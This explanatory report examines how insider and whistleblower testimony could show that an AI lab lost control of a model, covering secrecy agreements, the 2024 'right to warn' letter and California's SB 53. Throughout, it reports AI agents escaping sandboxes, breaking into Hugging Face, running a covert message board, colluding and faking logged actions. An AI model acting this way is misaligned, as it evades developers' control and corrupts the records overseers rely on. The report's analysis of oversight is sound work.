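# Whistleblower Testimony as Evidence That an AI Lab Lost Control of a Model

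## What an insider could know about a loss of control

In AI safety, loss of control means that an AI model acts against its developer's intent in a way the developer fails to prevent or stop. A model might leave its sandbox, the closed computing environment where the developer tests it, or access another system without permission. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do much of their work on unreleased models, so a loss of control could happen entirely on the company's own machines. The people in a position to know about it would be insiders: current and former employees, contractors, board members, and outside evaluators with access to non-public work. An insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower.

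Suppose a forecasting question asks whether an AI company will lose control of a model by the end of the year. The year ends with no announcement from the company, but a former employee says it happened in March. Any other witnesses still work there. How much the account should count depends on what the employee could see from their job and on the question's wording.

Without insiders, outsiders have few ways to learn that a lab has lost control of a model. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 practitioners about whether investigators could detect a loss of control from public traces, such as network records and the transcripts that users post online. They concluded that this is partly feasible, but that public traces alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold many of the most telling records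 (internal logs, and the telemetry that tracks what a model is doing). Companies also use models internally, sometimes for a long time before release, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that they will never release the best ones. By November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating that possibility, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that there is no settled view of what a company should disclose about models it uses only in-house. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on research on corporate wrongdoing, which suggests that whistleblowers help most where outsiders lack such information.

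The victim of a model's attack is one kind of outsider who may know about it before the company does. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. There is no such outside witness when a model stays on its developer's machines.

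### Grades of loss of control

"Loss of control" covers events of very different severity. In the least serious, a model tries to leave its sandbox and fails. In a more serious case, the model gets out, but somebody notices and shuts it down. In the most serious, the model keeps acting after its developer tries to stop it.

Blocked escape attempts are common. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model sought to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, where the task had no solution inside the sandbox. Anonymous sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents of troubling model behaviour. That count includes both failed and successful attempts to get past safeguards. An insider who truthfully said "our model tried to escape" would therefore add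 little to what is already public. Successful escapes have also been documented. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents in May 2026 in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and The Decoder lists sandbox escapes among them.

It can be hard to tell whether an escape was stopped or continued. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes agents that had taken over an internal software server and were using it as a message board. Staff took the server offline on 5 July, changed its settings over that day and the next, and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July agents found a new way to leave each other messages. Some staff already knew about the message board when the fixes went in, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not. An honest witness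 could describe the episode as two escapes or as a single one that survived an attempt to stop it.

Published definitions differ on when loss of control begins. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) say an agent loses control only if it does something unauthorised, the action changes something observable outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change. They ran 1,800 simulated tasks with five models, none with a malicious instruction. When the software that condensed an agent's history left out the operator's limits, and a forbidden action was available, the rate of loss of control reached 55% in their main study, and it fell to zero when the limits were restored. They scored each run from the state of the simulated systems and ignored the model's statements about itself. This standard is useful for a witness, who can testify to what changed on which machine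 without claiming to know the model's goals.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps the term for systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no agreed definition in the literature and proposed three degrees: deviation, which is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which is difficult but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They also quote a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose wording is broad enough to take in any system that departs from its operators' rules. The definitions give different answers for the same event:

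| Definition | Blocked attempt | Stopped escape | Model that keeps acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, if it breaks an operator's rule | Yes | Yes |
| Ying and colleagues | No | Yes, if it had an outside effect | Yes, if it had an outside effect |
| Stix and colleagues | No degree, unless it did some harm | Deviation, or bounded if hard to contain | Bounded, or strict if permanent and extreme |
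| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No | Only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |

Some writers describe loss of control as a condition instead of an event. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) places it at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. An insider might sincerely believe that their company had passed that point but be unable to say when. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 is normal operation, level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. An insider's account is easier to place on a scale like that than to classify as showing a loss of control or not.

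### Who sees what

People inside a company see different parts of the same event, as OpenAI's own chronology of 2026 shows. The staff who run training and evaluations are closest to the model, since they can read transcripts of its reasoning and actions. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. Security staff see alarms, such as the one on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a scan for machines that would accept a connection. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that somebody had gained administrator powers over the server, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered.

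If a member of the May team had gone to a newspaper in June, their account would have been true and first-hand but would have missed the takeover of the server. A security engineer speaking on 6 July could have described the takeover but might have known nothing about what happened in May. Insiders can also miss an event altogether. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff did not notice for weeks that the models had begun to collude.

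Managers mostly hear about incidents from the people below them, but they know first-hand how the company responded, including who asked for a pause, who refused it, and what the release schedule was. Board members are usually further removed and depend on what executives tell them, though they can testify first-hand about what the company told the board. A contractor may see a small part of the evidence in great detail, such as a batch of transcripts to grade, without knowing which model produced them or whether the events in them were simulated.

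Outside evaluators get a wider view, but only for a short time and on the company's terms. After the July break-in, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three had about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI set the range of dates and could redact non-public information. The evaluators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. METR had asked for much more access, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data.

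An insider who has read the logs may still be wrong about what happened. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked some of the logged actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The fakes they caught were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. So "I read the log" is weaker evidence than "I saw the server go down", and both are stronger than "the security team told us a model got out". One account will often contain all three kinds of statement, and a careful reader has to separate them. Two engineers who repeat the same security briefing count as one source on the incident.

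### Four forms of whistleblowing

Whistleblowing can mean four different acts. One is reporting internally, to a manager, a hotline or the board. Months before the July break-in, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives ignored them, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). An internal report leaves a dated record that is valuable later, but outsiders learn nothing from it at the time.

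CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* explains that, under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, an insider can also report to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. These authorities can demand documents that a newspaper cannot, but the public may never hear of the insider's report. The authorities may also find that they have no law to enforce. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the case of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be dangerous without breaking any existing law.

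Speaking publicly under one's own name is rarer and riskier for the speaker. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, published a statement on X in September 2026 and told a New York City Council hearing on 5 October that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", as AFP's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reported. Anyone can look up where Coxon worked and ask what someone in those jobs could have seen. When a source speaks to a journalist anonymously, only the journalist can do that. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), for example, identifies the five people who described years of internal security complaints only as "five people familiar with the matter".

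The same information can pass through more than one of these forms. The e-mails to OpenAI's executives began as an internal report and became public evidence once The New York Times had seen them. Some cases fit none of the four well. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who had allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety group, according to *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (Washenko, 2026). Such a group can't compel anything, but it can publish what it knows or pass it on to someone who can act.

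Insider testimony, whatever its form, can report an incident or warn of danger. An incident report includes a model, an action and a date, such as a particular agent reaching the internet from its sandbox on a particular day. A warning is about what could happen, or how badly prepared the company is. The e-mails to OpenAI's executives were a warning that proved well founded, but nobody could have cited them as proof that a model had escaped. Coxon's statement that companies do not know how to keep AI systems from pursuing goals their developers never set is also a warning. The two dozen or more sources in the November story by Mills are harder to classify. They said that unreleased models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, which is a claim about the past, but they did not identify a particular test or date. Warnings like these can reasonably raise a forecaster's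 probability that something will go wrong, but they cannot show that it already has.

### What a forecasting question asks of a witness

The writer of a forecasting question sets rules in advance for what event counts, by what deadline, and often what evidence is needed. After the deadline, a resolver, who may be a person, a panel or the site's staff, resolves the question by applying the rules and declaring the answer Yes or No. The wording affects how much the resolver has to judge. For "Will OpenAI lose control of a model in 2026, according to credible reports?", the resolver must decide what losing control means and whom to believe. "Will OpenAI confirm before 1 January 2027 that one of its models reached the internet from a sandbox without permission?" requires almost no judgement, but whistleblower testimony could not make the answer Yes unless the company confirmed the event. Stix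 and colleagues warn that without a usable definition, people will raise false alarms over minor events and misjudge the early signs of serious ones. A loosely worded question invites both mistakes.

The delay between an event and its disclosure can change how a forecasting question resolves. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages in May 2026, and the company described this publicly in August. Suppose a question with a 30 June deadline counted such behaviour as a loss of control. It would resolve No if the rules required public evidence by the deadline, but Yes if they required only that the event had happened by then and let the resolver wait for evidence. Many questions also resolve No when no acceptable evidence turns up, so a No may mean only that nobody came forward.

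An insider's account therefore has to pass three tests before it can settle anything. It has to be credible, which depends on whether the witness was in a position to see what they describe and whether there is reason to think they are honest and careful. It has to be checkable against a document, a log or a second witness who did not get the story from the first. And it has to come in time for the resolver to use it. An account can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a former employee might describe the events of March honestly and have a transcript that proves the account. If they come forward the following January, a week after the resolver closed the question at No, their account is too late to count.

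## Secrecy agreements and the 2024 "right to warn" letter

If an engineer leaves an AI company knowing that one of its models escaped its sandbox, whether outsiders ever hear about it depends partly on what the engineer has signed. A confidentiality agreement, or nondisclosure agreement (NDA), is a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. These are common in the technology industry. A nondisparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. An engineer bound only by a confidentiality agreement could still tell a reporter that they quit because they thought the company reckless, but a nondisparagement agreement would forbid that. Until May 2024, OpenAI demanded both promises from people who left, and few outsiders knew because the agreement also barred signers from mentioning it.

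### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests gradually. Employees tend to think of vested equity as theirs, like salary they have already been paid. Equity often makes up most of what an OpenAI employee expects to earn, according to Vox, which obtained hundreds of pages of internal documents in May 2024.

Several documents together created the pressure to sign. Under the founding papers of the holding company that handles staff equity, departing employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, so the clause gave little indication of what OpenAI would ask people to sign.

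OpenAI put much more into its release agreement. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who broke the story, had seen the agreement and reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that it barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed breached it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. A contract normally requires each side to give something, but OpenAI offered only to let employees keep equity they had already earned.

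The deadlines made it hard to get advice. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, although the equity documents allowed 60. When one departing employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. When one man turned down the first version and found a lawyer, OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel his equity and instead told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell their shares. He would have kept his equity but had no obvious way to sell it.

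The ban on mentioning the agreement was probably its most misleading part for outsiders trying to judge OpenAI. If former staff can say they have promised not to criticise a company, listeners know not to read much into their silence. These former staff couldn't disclose that promise, so outsiders could mistake their silence for contentment.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

The arrangement could stay secret only if everyone signed, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused. He had quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever a human can). He had nearly $2 million at stake. Because he had not agreed to stay silent, he could confirm publicly that he had given up the money, and Piper could report a named person's account alongside the agreement.

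OpenAI's position shifted within days. A spokesperson first told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company said they understood this to be a change of policy. On 18 May 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on social media. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it.

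Vox then published documents that made this hard to accept. Altman's signature was on the holding company's papers, dated 10 April 2023, which gave the company several ways to take back equity or block its sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the team had caught the provision about a month earlier, but Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that spelled out the 60-day condition. Executives sometimes sign papers without reading them closely, so the signatures don't prove what either of them knew. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, stated in a court declaration that Altman had lied directly to employees about this. Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor, filed the declaration with a brief from 12 former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

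OpenAI soon announced that it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. On 23 May it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Under those terms, Kokotajlo would keep his equity. That summer the company repeated the pledge in a letter to US lawmakers, with the same exception for mutual agreements, as NDTV (2024) reported.

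The exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee, may matter more than it sounds. Senior people are the most likely to have had the bargaining power to get such an agreement, and the most likely to know how the leadership handled a serious incident. OpenAI also kept its discretion over who may take part in a tender offer. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it didn't expect this to change, which is reassuring but not a promise.

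### The complaint to the SEC

The exit papers may also have been illegal. On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, about a formal complaint against OpenAI. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the letter urged the agency to enforce its rules swiftly and aggressively.

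The main rule in question was SEC Rule 21F-17. Its text appears in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. The rule forbids any action that impedes a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement for that purpose. The wording of a contract can therefore be enough to break the rule, even if the SEC finds no whistleblower whom the company actually silenced.

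The lawyers' letter listed four faults in OpenAI's agreements:

- The nondisparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

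The lawyers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They also tried to pre-empt the defence that OpenAI had already fixed the problem. The SEC's first case of this kind, in 2015, was against the engineering company KBR, which it penalised even though KBR had agreed to change its wording and contact former staff.

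These are allegations by the whistleblowers' lawyers, not findings by the SEC. On 1 August, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman to ask how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it (Grassley, 2024). The answer would have shown whether the consent requirement had stopped anyone in practice. Later that month, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan sent questions about how OpenAI protects whistleblowers.

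Rule 21F-17 would be of limited use to the engineer who knows about March, because it protects conversations with the SEC about securities law. A model's escape from its sandbox doesn't violate securities law, but hiding the escape from investors might. The engineer could therefore complain to the SEC that the company had misled investors, but the rule would not protect them for telling a newspaper what the model did.

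### The "right to warn" letter

Between OpenAI's reversal and the letter to the SEC, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a broader appeal, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 4 June. Seven signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic. The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, stayed anonymous. In all, 11 of the 13 came from OpenAI, but nobody who still worked there gave a name. The letter doesn't explain each person's choice, though the signers wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation, given past cases across the industry. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed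 the letter.

The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and dangers of their systems that outsiders don't, and have only a weak duty to tell governments and none to tell anyone else. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the company, which may be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower laws are insufficient because they mostly concern illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers, including loss of control, were not yet regulated.

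They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with economic benefits that have already vested.
2. It will help to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
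3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees can take their concerns to those same bodies or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last principle, the signers accepted that employees should use a proper anonymous process before going public, once one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public directly.

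The letter describes no specific incident, such as a model escaping or a test going wrong. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. It found only one specific complaint in the accompanying interviews, Kokotajlo's claim about Microsoft's testing of its Bing search engine, which Microsoft denied. The omission is not a serious flaw, because the letter was about the right to speak. But a reader cannot tell whether the signers had no incident to report or had one that their confidentiality agreements kept them from describing.

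### Answers and objections

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee. This only partly answered the signers, who had complained that staff could report problems only to the company.

The most obvious objection concerns trade secrets. AI companies compete on methods that a rival could copy from a few pages of notes, and that foreign governments would also like to have. In its revised whistleblowing policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It said that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures (reports for which employers cannot legally punish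 them). It gave national security as one reason.

The signers had already conceded much of this by asking for open criticism only where staff protect trade secrets. The best proof of an incident often contains many trade secrets. A transcript of a model breaking out of its sandbox also shows what the model can do, how the company tests it and which tools it uses. The engineer could perhaps say that a model reached the internet on a certain day in March without revealing much to a competitor, but proving it would be harder to do without revealing more.

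Staff might also go public too readily. An employee who sees one part of an incident may mistake a planned test for an escape, or may not know that another team has already dealt with the problem. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) makes a similar argument about handling safety concerns in ordinary work, saying that judging them can take a lot of context and that people can disagree about a decision even when nothing has gone wrong. Managers who expect safety researchers to talk to the press may also stop inviting them to meetings, and then the people most likely to recognise a loss of control would see less of the evidence.

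The request to protect people who go public as a last resort partly addresses this concern, because it applies only after other processes have failed. But the signers did not say who decides that a process has failed. An employee whose report led to no change might think the process had obviously failed, while the company might think it had considered the report and reasonably disagreed. Internal reporting can fail, as it did when executives ignored the two OpenAI employees' e-mails.

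### What became of the four requests

OpenAI has gone furthest in meeting the request to stop gagging critics. It withdrew its nondisparagement clauses and promised not to cancel vested equity, with the gaps described above. Anthropic promised, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing the risks of its models), not to use nondisparagement clauses in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. It added that no such clause would stop anyone from disclosing that it exists. Google DeepMind appears to have made no equivalent public promise, though Nanda signed the 2024 letter by name while working there. California's SB 53 has begun to limit gag contracts, and the proposed federal act would do the same nationally.

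Companies handle anonymous reporting differently. OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports around the clock, in April 2024, two months before the letter. It published its first whistleblowing policy that October (OpenAI, 2024) and a much longer revision in January 2026. Under the revised policy, the company cannot see metadata that might identify an anonymous reporter, and it aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days. Staff may also go to outside authorities, such as the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI first.

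The reports go to OpenAI's compliance team, however, but the signers had asked for them to go straight to the board or to an independent organisation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the earlier policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version significantly or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations and was the most comprehensive policy of any frontier AI company. But it found no way for whistleblowers to appeal an outcome, and no clear sign that the compliance team is independent of the company's lawyers and executives.

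Under the policy, when somebody reports misconduct such as fraud, OpenAI gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a rule. When somebody raises an AI safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and the policy states that this is not a formal investigation. If an employee reported that a model had escaped and later spoke publicly, the company's files could show that they had raised the matter, which would have some value as evidence, but might therefore contain no finding on whether the model had escaped.

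Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for its staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for potential breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to an employee, the anonymous channel runs on an outside company's platform, where people can upload documents and file a report from a private device or after they have left Anthropic. That comes fairly close to what the signers wanted, at least for reports to the company. But Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and its other whistleblowing policies are not public, as AIWI pointed out. The published policy might not cover a sandbox escape that broke no commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

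Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) compared the companies, though it may have a good internal one. AIWI also found no public policy in January 2026. The institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, also surveyed the companies. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records four answers to a question about whether a policy protects people who report in good faith without being certain that a violation occurred, and all four are yes. That is the right protection for a witness who has seen only part of an incident. But a company's survey answer about a policy that outsiders can't read is weaker evidence than the policy itself.

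The companies have done less to let staff take their concerns to the public. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct, under unauthorised disclosure of confidential information. Its appendix for the European Union says the law there may, in limited circumstances, protect someone who goes public, for example if they have already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. OpenAI offers no such exception to its American staff. The policy's general definition of who it covers also leaves out former employees, although the European appendix includes them.

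People do criticise these companies publicly, usually after leaving. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), by a former employee, accuses powerful people and institutions of abandoning their promises on AI ethics. The essay doesn't quote private conversations without permission, and it warns readers that they can't verify its descriptions of those conversations and should weigh them accordingly. The author says this meant cutting material that would have supported the argument. So even a critic who feels free to speak may leave out details that readers need to check the account.

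None of the three companies appears to have accepted the last request, which was to protect people who publicly share confidential information after other processes have failed. OpenAI's policy and its firing of the three employees in October 2026 both suggest that it has not.

### What still keeps staff quiet

An OpenAI employee can now say that the company is reckless without breaking a nondisparagement promise, but describing the incident that convinced them is still risky. The revised policy also treats taking documents outside the company's computer systems as theft, unless the law protects it. An engineer who kept a transcript of the incident could therefore be in more trouble than one who relied on memory, even though the transcript is better evidence.

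Money also deters employees from speaking out, because OpenAI's 2024 promise covers only vested equity. An employee whose shares vest over four years and who loses their job after one keeps a quarter of the shares and loses the rest. At a company whose value is rising fast, the rest could be worth far more than their salary. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", which means the company can dismiss them without showing a good reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that the prospect of losing future payouts may be enough to stop them from coming forward. Jacob Coxon, who spoke out in September 2026, forfeited equity.

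AIWI warns that a company's written promise not to retaliate generally gives employees no right they can enforce in court unless it says so explicitly. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure is of little use in judging whether reporting internally is more dangerous than going outside, because most whistleblowers report internally first. AIWI puts the share at 75% for successful SEC cases in 2021. According to AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employer's policy.

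The cause of some dismissals is disputed. In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI told her that the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by The Currency. She called the allegation "absolutely false". According to TechSpot, OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* calls the affair "shady".

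The public facts fit either version. An executive can oppose a product and also mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a complaint as a pretext. Deciding between them would take the personnel file and testimony from the people involved. The dispute was also about what ChatGPT should be allowed to produce, not about a model escaping. But OpenAI's other employees probably couldn't tell which version was true. Someone deciding whether to report a safety problem would have to consider that they too might lose their job for a stated reason that outsiders couldn't check. That could deter them even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

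### Why silence is weak evidence

Most of the people who speak out have already left their company. Of the seven who signed the 2024 letter by name, only one still worked at the kind of company it addressed. Those who speak can usually afford to lose the money, or care enough to lose it anyway. They are probably also more worried than their former colleagues, since someone who thinks the danger is small has little reason to give up money for the right to talk about it. A few alarmed former employees therefore don't represent opinion inside the company.

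The same selection makes it hard to learn anything from staff who stay quiet. Their silence is evidence that nothing happened only to the extent that someone would have spoken up if something had. They might say nothing because there was no incident, or because they don't know about one that occurred, believe the company handled it properly, or fear for their jobs.

The OpenAI case shows that people can have mixed reasons for staying silent. After the exit papers became public, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* collected statements from former employees about whether they were still bound by a non-disparagement promise. One had left before any equity vested, so OpenAI had none to threaten. Another had signed the secret release but assumed at the time that it did not really allow OpenAI to sue over a true and reasonable remark. Lawyers later advised that the agreement was probably unenforceable.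 This person had sold all their equity the year before, to avoid a conflict of interest with their work at METR, and did not recall ever thinking that the company could take it back. An outsider who learned of the contract would naturally have blamed it for this person's silence, and might well have been wrong. Even after OpenAI released people from the agreements, most of them made no immediate public comment.

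A "canary" is a dated public statement that a person has signed no agreement whose existence they can't mention. If they later sign one, they take the statement down or stop updating it, and anyone watching can guess why without being told. The idea comes from internet companies, which use it to hint that they have received a secret government order. It works only for people who posted a statement beforehand and keep it current, and it can reveal secret agreements but not incidents. An employee under an ordinary confidentiality agreement could truthfully leave the statement up while knowing that a model had escaped.

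Silence from staff is somewhat reassuring when hundreds of people must have known about an event and some of them have since left with little to lose. It is much less reassuring when the only witnesses are one small team that still works at the company. In June 2026, it would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of public complaints by staff that OpenAI's agents were behaving properly, because the agents were already using their message board.

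## What California's SB 53 protects

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, it has given staff at some AI companies in California legal protection in addition to their employers' promises. The law requires AI developers to publish safety information and tell the state about certain incidents, and it forbids them to punish employees for certain reports. An employee's protection often depends on whether the company has broken one of its own duties under the law.

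The law applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training that modifies the model. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, have the heavier duties. Outsiders can't always tell which companies pass the computing threshold. In late January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research group LawAI, listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies have probably passed the thresholds since.

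### What counts as an incident

Much of the law rests on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
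- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. LawAI points out that the definition also does not cover a cyberattack, however large, that a person directs a model to carry out.

Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and there are four kinds:

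1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or takes a copy, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

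The law does not define loss of control, but this matters less because a loss-of-control incident requires an injury. A model could escape its sandbox, spend weeks on the internet and copy another company's files, and this would not count as a loss-of-control incident unless somebody was hurt. Deception requires no injury, and it is the only one of the four kinds of incident that could apply to a model that never leaves its developer's machines and harms nobody.

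The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of these definitions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that Hugging Face found somebody had accessed five customer datasets. No injuries were reported. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", the news site Mission Local reported. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did. None of them triggered the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

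Snow's answer is easy to defend for three of the four kinds. LawAI's separate commentary on the attack rules those three out, and finds that the breach may meet parts of the deception definition but that it is far from clear it meets all of them. The law expressly excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this exclusion covers OpenAI's evaluation, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The definition's last element is probably harder to prove, because somebody would have to show that agents stealing the answers to a test had materially raised the risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

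### Who may report what

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its labour code, protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. SB 53 created new legal duties for AI companies, so employees can now also report violations of those duties. It also gave a smaller group, "covered employees", the right to report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken.

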